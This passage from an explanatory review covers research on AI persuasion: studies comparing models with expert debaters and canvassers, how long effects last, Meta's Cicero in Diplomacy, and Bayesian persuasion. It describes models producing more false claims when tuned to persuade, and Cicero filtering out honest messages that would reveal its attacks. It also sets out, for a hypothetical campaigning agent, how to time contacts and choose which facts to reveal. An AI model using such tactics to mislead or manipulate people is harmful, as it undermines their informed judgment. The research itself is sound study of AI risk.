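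Information about the person added surprisingly little, less than one point in every version. In some versions, the system had the participant's initial rating and written reasons. In others, it also had nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though other researchers have reported larger effects. A chatbot already adjusts to whatever a person tells it, so a file of personal details probably has less to add. An agent that researched the committee members in the Market Street case might therefore gain little from that research once they were talking to it. The research could still help it decide beforehand whom to approach and when.

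### More claims, and more false ones

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more fact-checkable claims. The number of these claims in a conversation explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. Comparing the eight prompts, they estimated that each extra claim was associated with a 0.30-point larger effect.

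GPT-4o's conversations in the first experiment provide a check on that figure. The model made about 8.0 claims per conversation with the facts prompt and 1.6 with the plain instruction. The extra 6.4 claims should add 6.4 × 0.30 ≈ 1.9 points, and the actual gain was 2.7, so the number of claims accounts for most of the gain. However, the researchers randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident or better organised.

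Hackenburg and colleagues inferred that AI could outdo even elite human persuaders because it can produce facts almost instantly. They tested this against human experts in 2026.

Many of the extra facts were wrong. Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, that share fell from 78% with other prompts to 62% with the facts prompt. The update that made GPT-4o more persuasive lowered its share of accurate claims by about 12.5 percentage points. GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

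To see what a determined campaigner might achieve, the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt and training looked most persuasive, and measured what happened in them:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
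| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

By these figures, someone in the most persuasive conditions heard roughly seven false claims and 16 accurate ones, compared with about one false claim and five accurate ones in an average conversation. In a nine-minute conversation, 22.5 claims would mean a new one every 24 seconds, too fast for almost anyone to check.

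The evidence suggests that false claims were not what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were also no more persuasive. Co-author David Rand's explanation, in Scientific American, is that a model making many claims runs out of accurate evidence and starts inventing claims to keep going.

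The errors matter for safety because a developer that rewarded a model only for changing minds could end up with one that misleads people, even if nobody asked it to lie. But the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't inevitable, since training on successful conversations made the open models about five percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive.

### What remained after a month

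Conversations with a model were initially more persuasive than 200-word messages it had written, which some participants read instead. GPT-4o's messages moved people 6.1 points, and its conversations moved them 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's messages moved people 6.9 points, and its conversations moved them 3.6 points more.

Hackenburg and colleagues call this advantage conclusive. In the two smaller American studies by Argyle and colleagues, interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger British experiments are better evidence that an immediate advantage exists. Whether it lasts is another matter:

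| GPT-4o, first experiment | Immediately | After one month |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Written message | 6.1 points | 3.0 points |

After the delay, 36% of the conversation's effect remained, which the researchers reasonably describe as a durable change of attitude. But about half of the written message's effect remained, so the conversation's lead had almost disappeared. The estimates are uncertain enough that the true lead could have been about a point in either direction.

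This weakens the case for seeking long conversations when an agent is trying to win a vote next month. Getting a resident to read 200 words is much easier than getting them to argue about traffic for nine minutes, and the result may be nearly the same by polling day. A conversation still seems better if the person has to decide at once, such as whether to sign a petition. The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) provide some direct evidence on this point, since they found that AI conversations had sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

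### Three shapes of growth

The fitted line implies diminishing returns, because each extra point requires about four times as much compute as the one before. But returns could diminish even faster, and the same group had earlier found signs of this. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 25,982 Americans for their views on a policy, most of whom had first read a short message by one of 24 models. The researchers measured each model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for compute.

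A straight line fitted to these results rises by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or 1.26 × 2.30 ≈ 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. It predicts that a model with a hundred times as many parameters would gain 5.8 points. A curve that levels off fits the existing models only slightly better, but it predicts a gain of 1.25 points, less than a quarter as much.

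Persuasiveness may level off because the largest models have no room left to improve on the basics. Very small models often wrote incoherently, left the topic or argued for the wrong side. Learning to avoid these mistakes makes a model far more persuasive, but the largest models already had perfect scores for avoiding them. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted statistically for these scores, the link between size and persuasiveness weakened.

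The conversation experiments show a hint of the same pattern. From the smallest Qwen model to the one with 7 billion parameters, compute rose 23-fold and the effect grew by 4.2 points. From there to the largest Llama model, compute rose about 217-fold, but the effect grew by only 3.3 points. The comparison is rough because these models come from different families. Hackenburg and colleagues kept the straight line because a flexible curve didn't predict significantly better.

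The trend could also slow for other reasons. Developers may be unable to keep increasing compute, and there may be psychological limits to how far anyone's views will shift. People could also learn to be more careful. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a brief general warning, shown before participants talked to a persuasive model, gave them some protection.

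Growth could also speed up if models acquire an ability that changes how they persuade. The table below compares the three possibilities, starting from 10.6 points. In the second column, each tenfold increase adds half as much as the one before. In the third, models gain a new ability at the second increase, which adds five points. Only the slope of the first column comes from data.

| Compute | Steady growth | Levelling off | Jump |
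|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 10 times | 12.2 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| 100 times | 13.8 | 11.8 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 times | 15.4 | 12.0 | 20.4 |

After one tenfold increase, the forecasts for steady growth and levelling off differ by 0.8 points. The third experiment measured the newer GPT-4o's effect with a margin of about 0.8 points either way, so the two would be hard to distinguish even with an experiment of that size. An ordinary change in post-training could easily hide the difference. A jump would be even harder to forecast, because the results before it would look exactly like steady growth.

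Jumps of this kind can happen without more compute. Switching from written messages to conversation added about three points, as much as the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. Memory, planning and tools could have a similar effect, but if they mainly raised the share of strangers who answer, an experiment with recruited participants wouldn't show it.

Compute is also only a stand-in for general ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, measured ability more directly by testing 18 models on 12 benchmarks of skills such as coding, mathematics and using tools. It also tested them separately for several dangers, and placed most in a "yellow zone" for persuasion and manipulation, past an early warning line but below the level it considers intolerable. Safety scores in this area gradually declined in newer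 models, which are usually more capable. This fits a correlation between general capability and persuasion risk, but the evidence is rather loose, because some smaller models also persuaded well and the laboratory's definition of the risk covers shifts in the opinions of other models as well as of people. The results also can't show which of the three shapes the growth follows.

### A persuader that can look things up

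Live web search might make an agent more persuasive, if facts are what persuade people. In the 19-model study, the researchers used search to check the claims, not to help the persuaders make them. At 0.30 points per claim, ten more claims would add three points. But the newer GPT-4o already made more than 25 claims in a conversation when told to use facts, and there is a limit to how many people can take in.

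Search would probably help more on subjects that a model knows little about. A chat model can recite national statistics on road accidents, but it is unlikely to know what happened on Market Street last spring. An agent could find the police figures and the minutes of the last meeting. If Rand is right about why accuracy falls, the agent would also make fewer false claims, because it would run out of true ones later. It could still mislead people by choosing only the facts that suit its side, and the accuracy scores wouldn't show that.

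To measure the effect of search, researchers would have to randomly give it to some copies of a persuader and not to others. A shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), tested a related case, an agent that used a real catalogue of e-books instead of the open web. Participants chose a book to receive. Some used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and others talked to an agent running on one of five leading models. When the agent was free to promote sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one, substantially more than when the search page or the agent only displayed those books prominently. Since the agent offered books from the catalogue whether or not it promoted any, the difference probably came from what it said about them rather than its ability to look them up.

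## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Until recently, the evidence suggested that language models persuade about as well as people do. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the participants' ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, the average difference would be half a point.

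The results of the seven studies varied more than chance would explain, and the average obscures some wins for each side. The studies are also old for this field. The search for them ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, and in five of those the message was under 200 words, which limits any advantage from saying more. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies one at a time in order of date, the estimate moved from a slight human advantage to roughly zero.

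Experienced debaters also seemed about evenly matched with AI. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 of them in 100 formal debates. It won 51.2% and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. But the raters judged who had debated better, which may not reflect who would change more minds.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was clearly more persuasive. They have since revised the paper, retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and added a follow-up survey from September 2026. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. In the first three, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and in the fourth, asked for a donation to charity. A website matched each persuadee on arrival with either a human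 or one of several leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without revealing which. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

### Who the humans were

The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders, and tried hard to give the better ones a chance of winning.

The first group were ordinary online workers. For the second, the researchers held a four-round tournament over three weeks among 1,154 such workers and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The third group were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They voted on which ten policy positions they would argue best, and everyone else had to argue the same ones. The fourth group were 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

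The top four persuaders in every group except the ordinary workers won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. This bonus averaged about £8.50 for the debaters.

| Human group | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
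| Tournament winners | £24 | Four days' notice and about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | Three weeks' notice, eight hours of paid research and about five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by about 12.9 points on average. The best tenth of ordinary workers moved people 2.5 points more than ordinary workers as a whole did, and international debaters added only another 1.1 points. Expertise helps, but the AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over people with no training.

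A few people could have been as persuasive as the AI even if the average human was not. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated an effect for each human in the first two experiments, counting debaters twice if they took part in both. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments. Their method pulls each person's result towards the group average, because someone with ten or twenty conversations can easily do well by luck. Without that correction, three estimates were individually significantly higher than the AI's, but about 16 would be expected by chance if the humans had been exactly as good as the AI. A rare human may be able to beat the AI, but these experiments found no evidence of one.

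The AI's lead was also larger with people who were harder to persuade. It was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed (the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 points at the 75th percentile. Part of this difference is probably because someone who starts at 85 can't move much higher. But the lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4.

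These were all typed conversations between strangers. Fundraising canvassers mostly work in person, where their faces and voices may help them. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. A former shopkeeper on the Market Street committee might also trust a neighbour of twenty years more than a well-informed stranger.

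### Fifty words against three hundred

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI replied in under a second, with an average of 294 words. Perhaps the humans argued just as well but couldn't write as much.

The second experiment tested this by improving the humans and slowing down the AI. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims.

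After coaching, the debaters' effect rose by only about one point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing. The AI still led them by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching, when measured against the AI's results in the first experiment alone. The 4.6 in the table is not comparable because it uses the AI's average over three experiments.

Slowing down the AI worked much better. Limiting it to about 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply, close to the debaters' own pace, cut its lead over the coached debaters to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. People rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, by about 12 points on each scale. Their sense of being understood fell about half as much, and they found the slower AI more human.

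This fits the idea that AI persuades through claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Across 13 combinations of persuader and experiment, claim density explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling covers the same distance. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and the unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one, so each doubling corresponds to roughly 4.2 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points.

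The earlier study of 19 models associated each extra claim with 0.30 points. At that rate, 25 more claims would have added 7.5 points, nearly twice what they added here. Extra claims apparently add less when there are already many. If the pattern continued, an AI that found enough material for 74 claims would gain another 2.6 points, provided people could still follow the argument.

The evidence that claim density caused the effect is good but not conclusive, because the restriction changed the AI's speed, length and number of claims all at once. When the researchers put the number of words and the number of claims into the same statistical model, claims predicted the effect better. The AI also used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, which is evidence against the explanation, suggested by some earlier research, that it persuaded people by sounding more certain.

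The number of claims explains the debaters' results less well. An increase of about 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. So the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, or the debaters must have persuaded people in some way that counting claims doesn't measure. The researchers found no evidence that avoiding facts helped. In most human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

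Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim could persuade a little. A longer list could be more likely to contain the one argument a particular person cares about. Or people could take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims. The second possibility matters most for agents. If only an argument about morning deliveries will change a committee member's mind, a persuader who knows this in advance can make one claim instead of 37.

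Whether the claims were true seems to have mattered very little. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, less than the number of all claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones. Some models were more accurate than the humans, and others were far less accurate.

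In a 14-minute chat, then, being wrong does almost nothing to hurt a persuader's chances. It might do more harm to an agent that writes on Monday and again on Thursday, because the other person has three days to look things up or ask somebody.

The setting also favoured speed. The website disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-generated text, and humans couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A human campaigner emailing the Market Street committee could spend an evening on 300 words and paste in the accident figures. The AI's lead in any one email might be much smaller than in live chat, though it could still write to every resident in the same evening.

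### Preparation without tools

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI persuaders as language models told to lead with information. They don't describe giving the models tools, planning aids or memory of earlier conversations. They mention web search only for fact-checking, which a separate system did afterwards.

The debaters worked more like agents than the AI did. They chose the issues, researched them for weeks, practised, and in the second experiment reviewed a record of what had worked. The AI did none of this and still won, so for a single conversation, preparation and feedback seem to have helped less than the ability to write quickly.

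Research and practice could still be valuable to an AI. The debaters could use their research only as fast as they could type, while an AI that had read the same material could put all of it into the conversation. If the AI kept records, it could also learn from thousands of conversations instead of 25. The experiments can't show how much this would add, because no version of the AI had these abilities.

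They also leave out most of what an agent would need to do before and after a conversation. No persuader could decide whom to approach, wait for a better moment or ask a colleague to speak in support, and the researchers had already secured people's attention, which Simon considers the harder part. The 12.9-point estimate covers only the effect per conversation.

Linch accepts the results but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is visible in the world, and so rates current AI between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in general. Hackenburg and colleagues claim superiority only in text conversation, and their evidence for that narrower claim is strong.

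### Pennies for Save the Children

The fourth experiment used real money. Eighteen canvassers from the same firm raised money for Save the Children, for which the firm had collected £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. After the conversation, each persuadee could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

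Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. There is little doubt that the AI raised more than the canvassers, since the difference was 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The original paper's claim that the AI was nearly three times as effective is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI increased the share of people who donated by six percentage points, and its donors gave about 13 pence more each.

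Linch objects that the paper "overstates its own results", since decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. The firm's record shows that its donors gave an average of £824,297 ÷ 22,583 ≈ £36.50 of their own money, whereas the participants gave away part of a bonus they had only just received. At £140 an hour, ten minutes of a canvasser's time cost about £23 and brought in less than seven pence, so no charity would raise money this way. The experiment does show that people will act on what an AI tells them when acting takes little money or effort, as do many of the actions a campaign might want.

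*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two earlier experiments by several of the same researchers, in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

These experiments also complicate the account based on claim density. The researchers tried eight strategies for getting people to sign. Telling the model to give facts about the issue, which works best for changing opinions, had the smallest effect, at 16.2 percentage points, while letting it combine all the strategies had the largest, at 23.7. Across models and instructions, there was no sign that the conditions that changed attitudes most also got the most signatures. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the analysis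 could easily have missed a moderate link, but a strong one is unlikely.

Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An agent collecting signatures to close Market Street might therefore do best to look for likely supporters, such as residents who have complained about traffic, rather than argue for the closure.

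The donation experiment partly accounted for this by having the AI talk about the effect of a donation instead of the issue in general. But it had no slowed-down version of the AI, so it's unclear whether speed and volume explain the AI's lead in raising money, as they seem to for opinions. The people being persuaded rated the AI higher than the canvassers on everything, including empathy, so their ratings don't help much in finding the explanation.

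### Coming back to the same person

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the persuadees again. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same statements as before, five to ten months after their conversation:

| Persuader | Immediately | After five to ten months | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
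| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the humans, but it had lost about 85% of its effect. The researchers saw no sign that its effect faded faster than the humans'. They had thought it might, because long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. When given a new £1 bonus, people who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser gave about as much as everyone else. The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, but the decline is too large for that to matter much.

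The effect seems to fade quickly at first and more slowly later. In the study of 19 models, 36% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. About 15% remained after ten months, whereas almost nothing would have if the effect had kept fading at the first month's rate. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and issues.

For an agent that can return, these figures allow a better estimate of what repetition might achieve. Suppose each conversation adds E points and a share r of the total survives until the next one. After many conversations, the effect that remains just before each new one approaches

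E × r ÷ (1 − r)

If each conversation moves a person 12.9 points and 36% of the shift survives each month, monthly conversations would keep them at least 12.9 × 0.36 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 7.3 points from where they started. With one conversation every ten months and 15% of the shift surviving between them, that minimum is only about 2.3 points. To maintain the shift, an agent would have to talk to the person often, and the person would have to keep replying.

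If the decision has a fixed date, most of the effect can come from one well-timed conversation. A conversation on the day before the vote would be worth 12.9 points. Adding conversations one, two and three months earlier would raise the total to about 19.8, so the three together would add about seven points, little more than half of what the last one achieves alone. An agent with the date of the committee's meeting might therefore do better to save its effort for the final days. It could also ask for an action that lasts, such as signing a petition on the spot, because the signature remains even if the resident loses interest a month later.

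These sums rely on later conversations working as well as the first, which the experiments didn't test. Many participants took part more than once, but within each experiment they discussed a different issue each time. *Talk2AI* is better suited to testing this, because it took 770 Italian adults through four rounds of persuasive conversations with AI and measured persuasion in each.

Repeated contact could even make later conversations more persuasive. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who came back to a chatbot over several sessions felt closer to it each time, found it more competent and told it more about themselves, whether or not the chatbot was personalised. The study can't establish whether closeness caused people to open up. But an agent with a memory could store what people tell it, and those who feel close to it may be more willing to reply the next time it writes.

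## Planning what to say in Cicero and later persuasion games

A persuader who can talk to the same person again has a reason to plan what to say. Meta's AI system Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy against people in 2022, was an early attempt to base an AI's messages on a plan. It used separate components for planning and for writing messages, so researchers can ask how much each contributed to its success.

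In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for regions called supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. One player's units can support another's attack, so players spend much of the negotiation discussing who will help whom. Promises aren't binding, and since only one player can win outright, alliances tend to end in betrayal.

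### From a plan to a message

Suppose Cicero is playing Italy and wants to take Bulgaria. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a process with four steps:

1. Cicero predicts what every player will do this turn, using the board and its own conversations with them.
2. It chooses a move for itself and a move that it wants from the player it is talking to. Here, Italy attacks Bulgaria and Austria supports the attack.
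3. A language model writes a message that fits this pair of moves, such as a request for Austria's support.
4. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's position.

Cicero repeated the calculation whenever it sent or received a message. Shi, who worked on the system, explains in *Persuasion for Social Good* (2025) that the team separated planning from talking because it is hard to control which strategy a language model follows in a long conversation.

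The second step matters most for persuasion. Cicero considered only moves the other player was likely to make, either because that player would benefit or because the conversation suggested it, and chose the one best for Cicero. On Market Street, this would mean asking the former shopkeeper for the most helpful thing she might agree to, perhaps a six-month trial with morning deliveries.

The researchers trained the language model to turn moves into messages using 40,408 online games with nearly 13 million messages between human players. But the moves people made were a poor guide to what their messages meant, because some players lied and others changed their minds later in the turn. The researchers therefore trained another model on apparently truthful exchanges and used it to infer which moves each message was about.

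Cicero was mostly honest because its messages reflected the move it intended to make. But honesty could give away an attack, so one filter estimated how each possible message would change Cicero's prospects and blocked the damaging ones. Experts preferred the allowed messages to the blocked ones in 62% of cases, only a little better than chance.

### Balancing gain against human habits

Cicero's predictions in the first step assume that each player wants to do well but also tends to play as people usually do. In symbols, player i tries to maximise

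Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, a probability for each possible move, π₋ᵢ is everyone else's policies, and uᵢ is the expected value of the player's position. The policy τᵢ comes from a model that imitates human players, and it depends on both the board and what people have said. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ, and λ sets how much that departure counts.

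The algorithm calculates a probability for each move a, in proportion to

τᵢ(a) × exp(Q(a) ÷ λ)

where Q(a) is the expected value of the move given what the others are likely to do. It then updates the predictions for all players repeatedly, because each player's best move depends on everyone else's.

In an invented example, England has promised to withdraw its fleet. The imitation model gives an 80% chance that England keeps the promise and a 20% chance that it attacks, but attacking is worth one unit more to England. If λ is 1, the odds of an attack are (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × e¹ ≈ 0.68, a probability of about 40%. If λ is 0.25, the odds are (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × e⁴ ≈ 13.6, a probability of about 93%. If λ is very large, the predicted probability stays close to 20%. Cicero therefore assigned a lower probability to a promise being kept when breaking it would benefit the sender, without using a separate lie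 detector for incoming messages.

Bakhtin and colleagues give a similar case from Cicero's play. As France, Cicero proposed a truce to England. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat, and withdrew its fleet. When England answered with hostility, Cicero expected an attack, so it attacked with its fleet and left its armies on the coast to defend. When England asked it to abandon two territories as well, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies on the coast.

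Cicero includes the human-like term because pure calculation works badly with human allies. An earlier system that learned only by playing against itself became superhuman in two-player versions of the game, but did poorly in games with several people because it hadn't learned their conventions. For its own moves, Cicero used a λ of only 0.003, so it could depart from human habits when doing so offered a clear gain.

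### Good messages, strong moves

Planning did improve Cicero's messages. Experts rated what three versions of the language model wrote in 126 game situations, before any filtering:

| Information given to the language model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
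| Conversation, board and planned moves | 87% | 93% | 37% |

These are experts' opinions of single messages, so they don't show whether the other player would have done what Cicero asked.

In the online league, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, who didn't know that one of their opponents was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the people. Seven equally skilled players would average 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

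A good tactician could get such a score without persuading anybody. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility in 24 new games between people and copies of Cicero. Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered their planned moves. The researchers counted a player as persuaded if the final orders included a move that wasn't in the original plan and that another player had suggested.

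A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games even if every player had been equally good. It also finished with more supply centres than people did when playing each of the seven powers, sometimes by a wide margin.

Cicero and people both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but Cicero was much less successful. Its attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, while people's attempts to persuade other people succeeded 21.1% of the time.

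Some of that gap may reflect distrust of machines. The researchers had told the players that an AI was taking part, and by the end most could tell which opponents it controlled. Players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people, although Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people did. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the original league, where nobody knew an AI was playing.

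Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which only three of the seven copies could send messages. The best form of communication gained a copy 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages from old games, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France gained a copy 2.8 more centres than playing Russia. But copies of Cicero were even harder to persuade than people, so the small effect of communication may not carry over to games with humans.

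Cicero's success therefore seems to have come mostly from its moves. It also looked less far ahead when it talked than when it chose moves. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it considered only how messages related to the current turn's moves, not how they might affect a relationship later. It also could not plan to ask a question, explain something or release information strategically.

### Choosing what to reveal

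Economists have a theory of that last skill called Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. Its standard example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible.

The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Without further evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor orders an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30%. But the prosecutor can choose a less exact investigation. Suppose it always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, this happens:

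| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Of the 60 defendants in the first column, 30 are guilty. The probability of guilt is 50%, so the judge convicts all 60. The prosecutor has doubled the conviction rate without lying, even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

No honest investigation could leave the judge thinking that more than 60% of defendants are at least 50% likely to be guilty. The judge's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average 30%, the probability the judge started with. If a share x of defendants end up with a probability of guilt of at least 50%, they contribute at least 0.5x to that average, so 0.5x can't exceed 0.3 and x can't exceed 60%.

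The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would be right in 70 cases out of 100. Following the evidence is also right in 70, because 30 guilty people go to prison and 40 innocent ones go free. The prosecutor planned the investigation to give the judge just enough information to act on. An agent campaigning to close Market Street might similarly ask the council for a traffic count on a school morning, when congestion is likely even if the street is usually quiet.

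The result depends on the prosecutor committing to an investigation in advance and reporting whatever it finds. If a persuader could hide unwelcome results, a careful judge would discount the ones it reported. A judge who didn't notice the selection could be misled far more than the theory allows.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built on this theory to train AI persuaders. One language model, the sender, tried to persuade another, the receiver, of a claim, using material from human debates. They trained the sender with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The reward depended on how favourable the receiver's final position was, compared with what the receiver's initial beliefs would have produced.

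After this training, a Llama model with three billion parameters could compete with much larger ones, and its improvement carried over to other kinds of receivers. But every receiver was a model, and the study's 45 human participants only read transcripts and judged whether the receiver had changed its position sensibly. In the study of 19 models, where the receivers were people, training open models on successful conversations had made almost no difference. Cheng and You used a different training method, which might still work on people, but it could also have taught the sender what sways a small language model.

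### Asking before arguing

Unlike the prosecutor, who knows what the judge cares about, an agent writing to a stranger usually has to find out what that person cares about. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this with a game called MindGames, in which a persuader has up to eight messages to get someone to choose a particular one of three policy proposals.

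The persuader knows how each of three proposals would affect three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The other player, the target, doesn't know four of these nine facts. Telling the target two particular facts makes the proposal the persuader wants look best, but telling it everything makes it choose a different one. In one game, the target initially prefers proposal C. It switches to A, the persuader's preferred proposal, when it learns that A would speed up development, which the target wants, and that C would make AI less safe. If it also learns that B would speed up development and increase trust, it chooses B.

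In this first version, the target was a scripted bot that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Sometimes the persuader could see what the bot knew and valued, and sometimes the persuader had to ask. The researchers compared 124 human persuaders with OpenAI's o1-preview, and in a follow-up, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, added the newer o3. Each figure comes from about 200 games:

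| Persuader | Success when the bot's preferences were hidden | Success when they were visible |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | about 18% | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

Revealing facts at random would succeed about 7.5% of the time at best. The models were very good at choosing which facts to reveal once they knew what the bot wanted, but they often didn't ask. In its first message, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. Hinting that it might ask about preferences didn't help much. But when the researchers made it choose between asking and revealing on every turn, it won 80% of games, though they ran only 20. It could evidently use the answers, and had failed because it started revealing facts before asking what the bot wanted.

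People had trouble with the game too. They did no better when they could see the bot's preferences, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many didn't fully understand the instructions.

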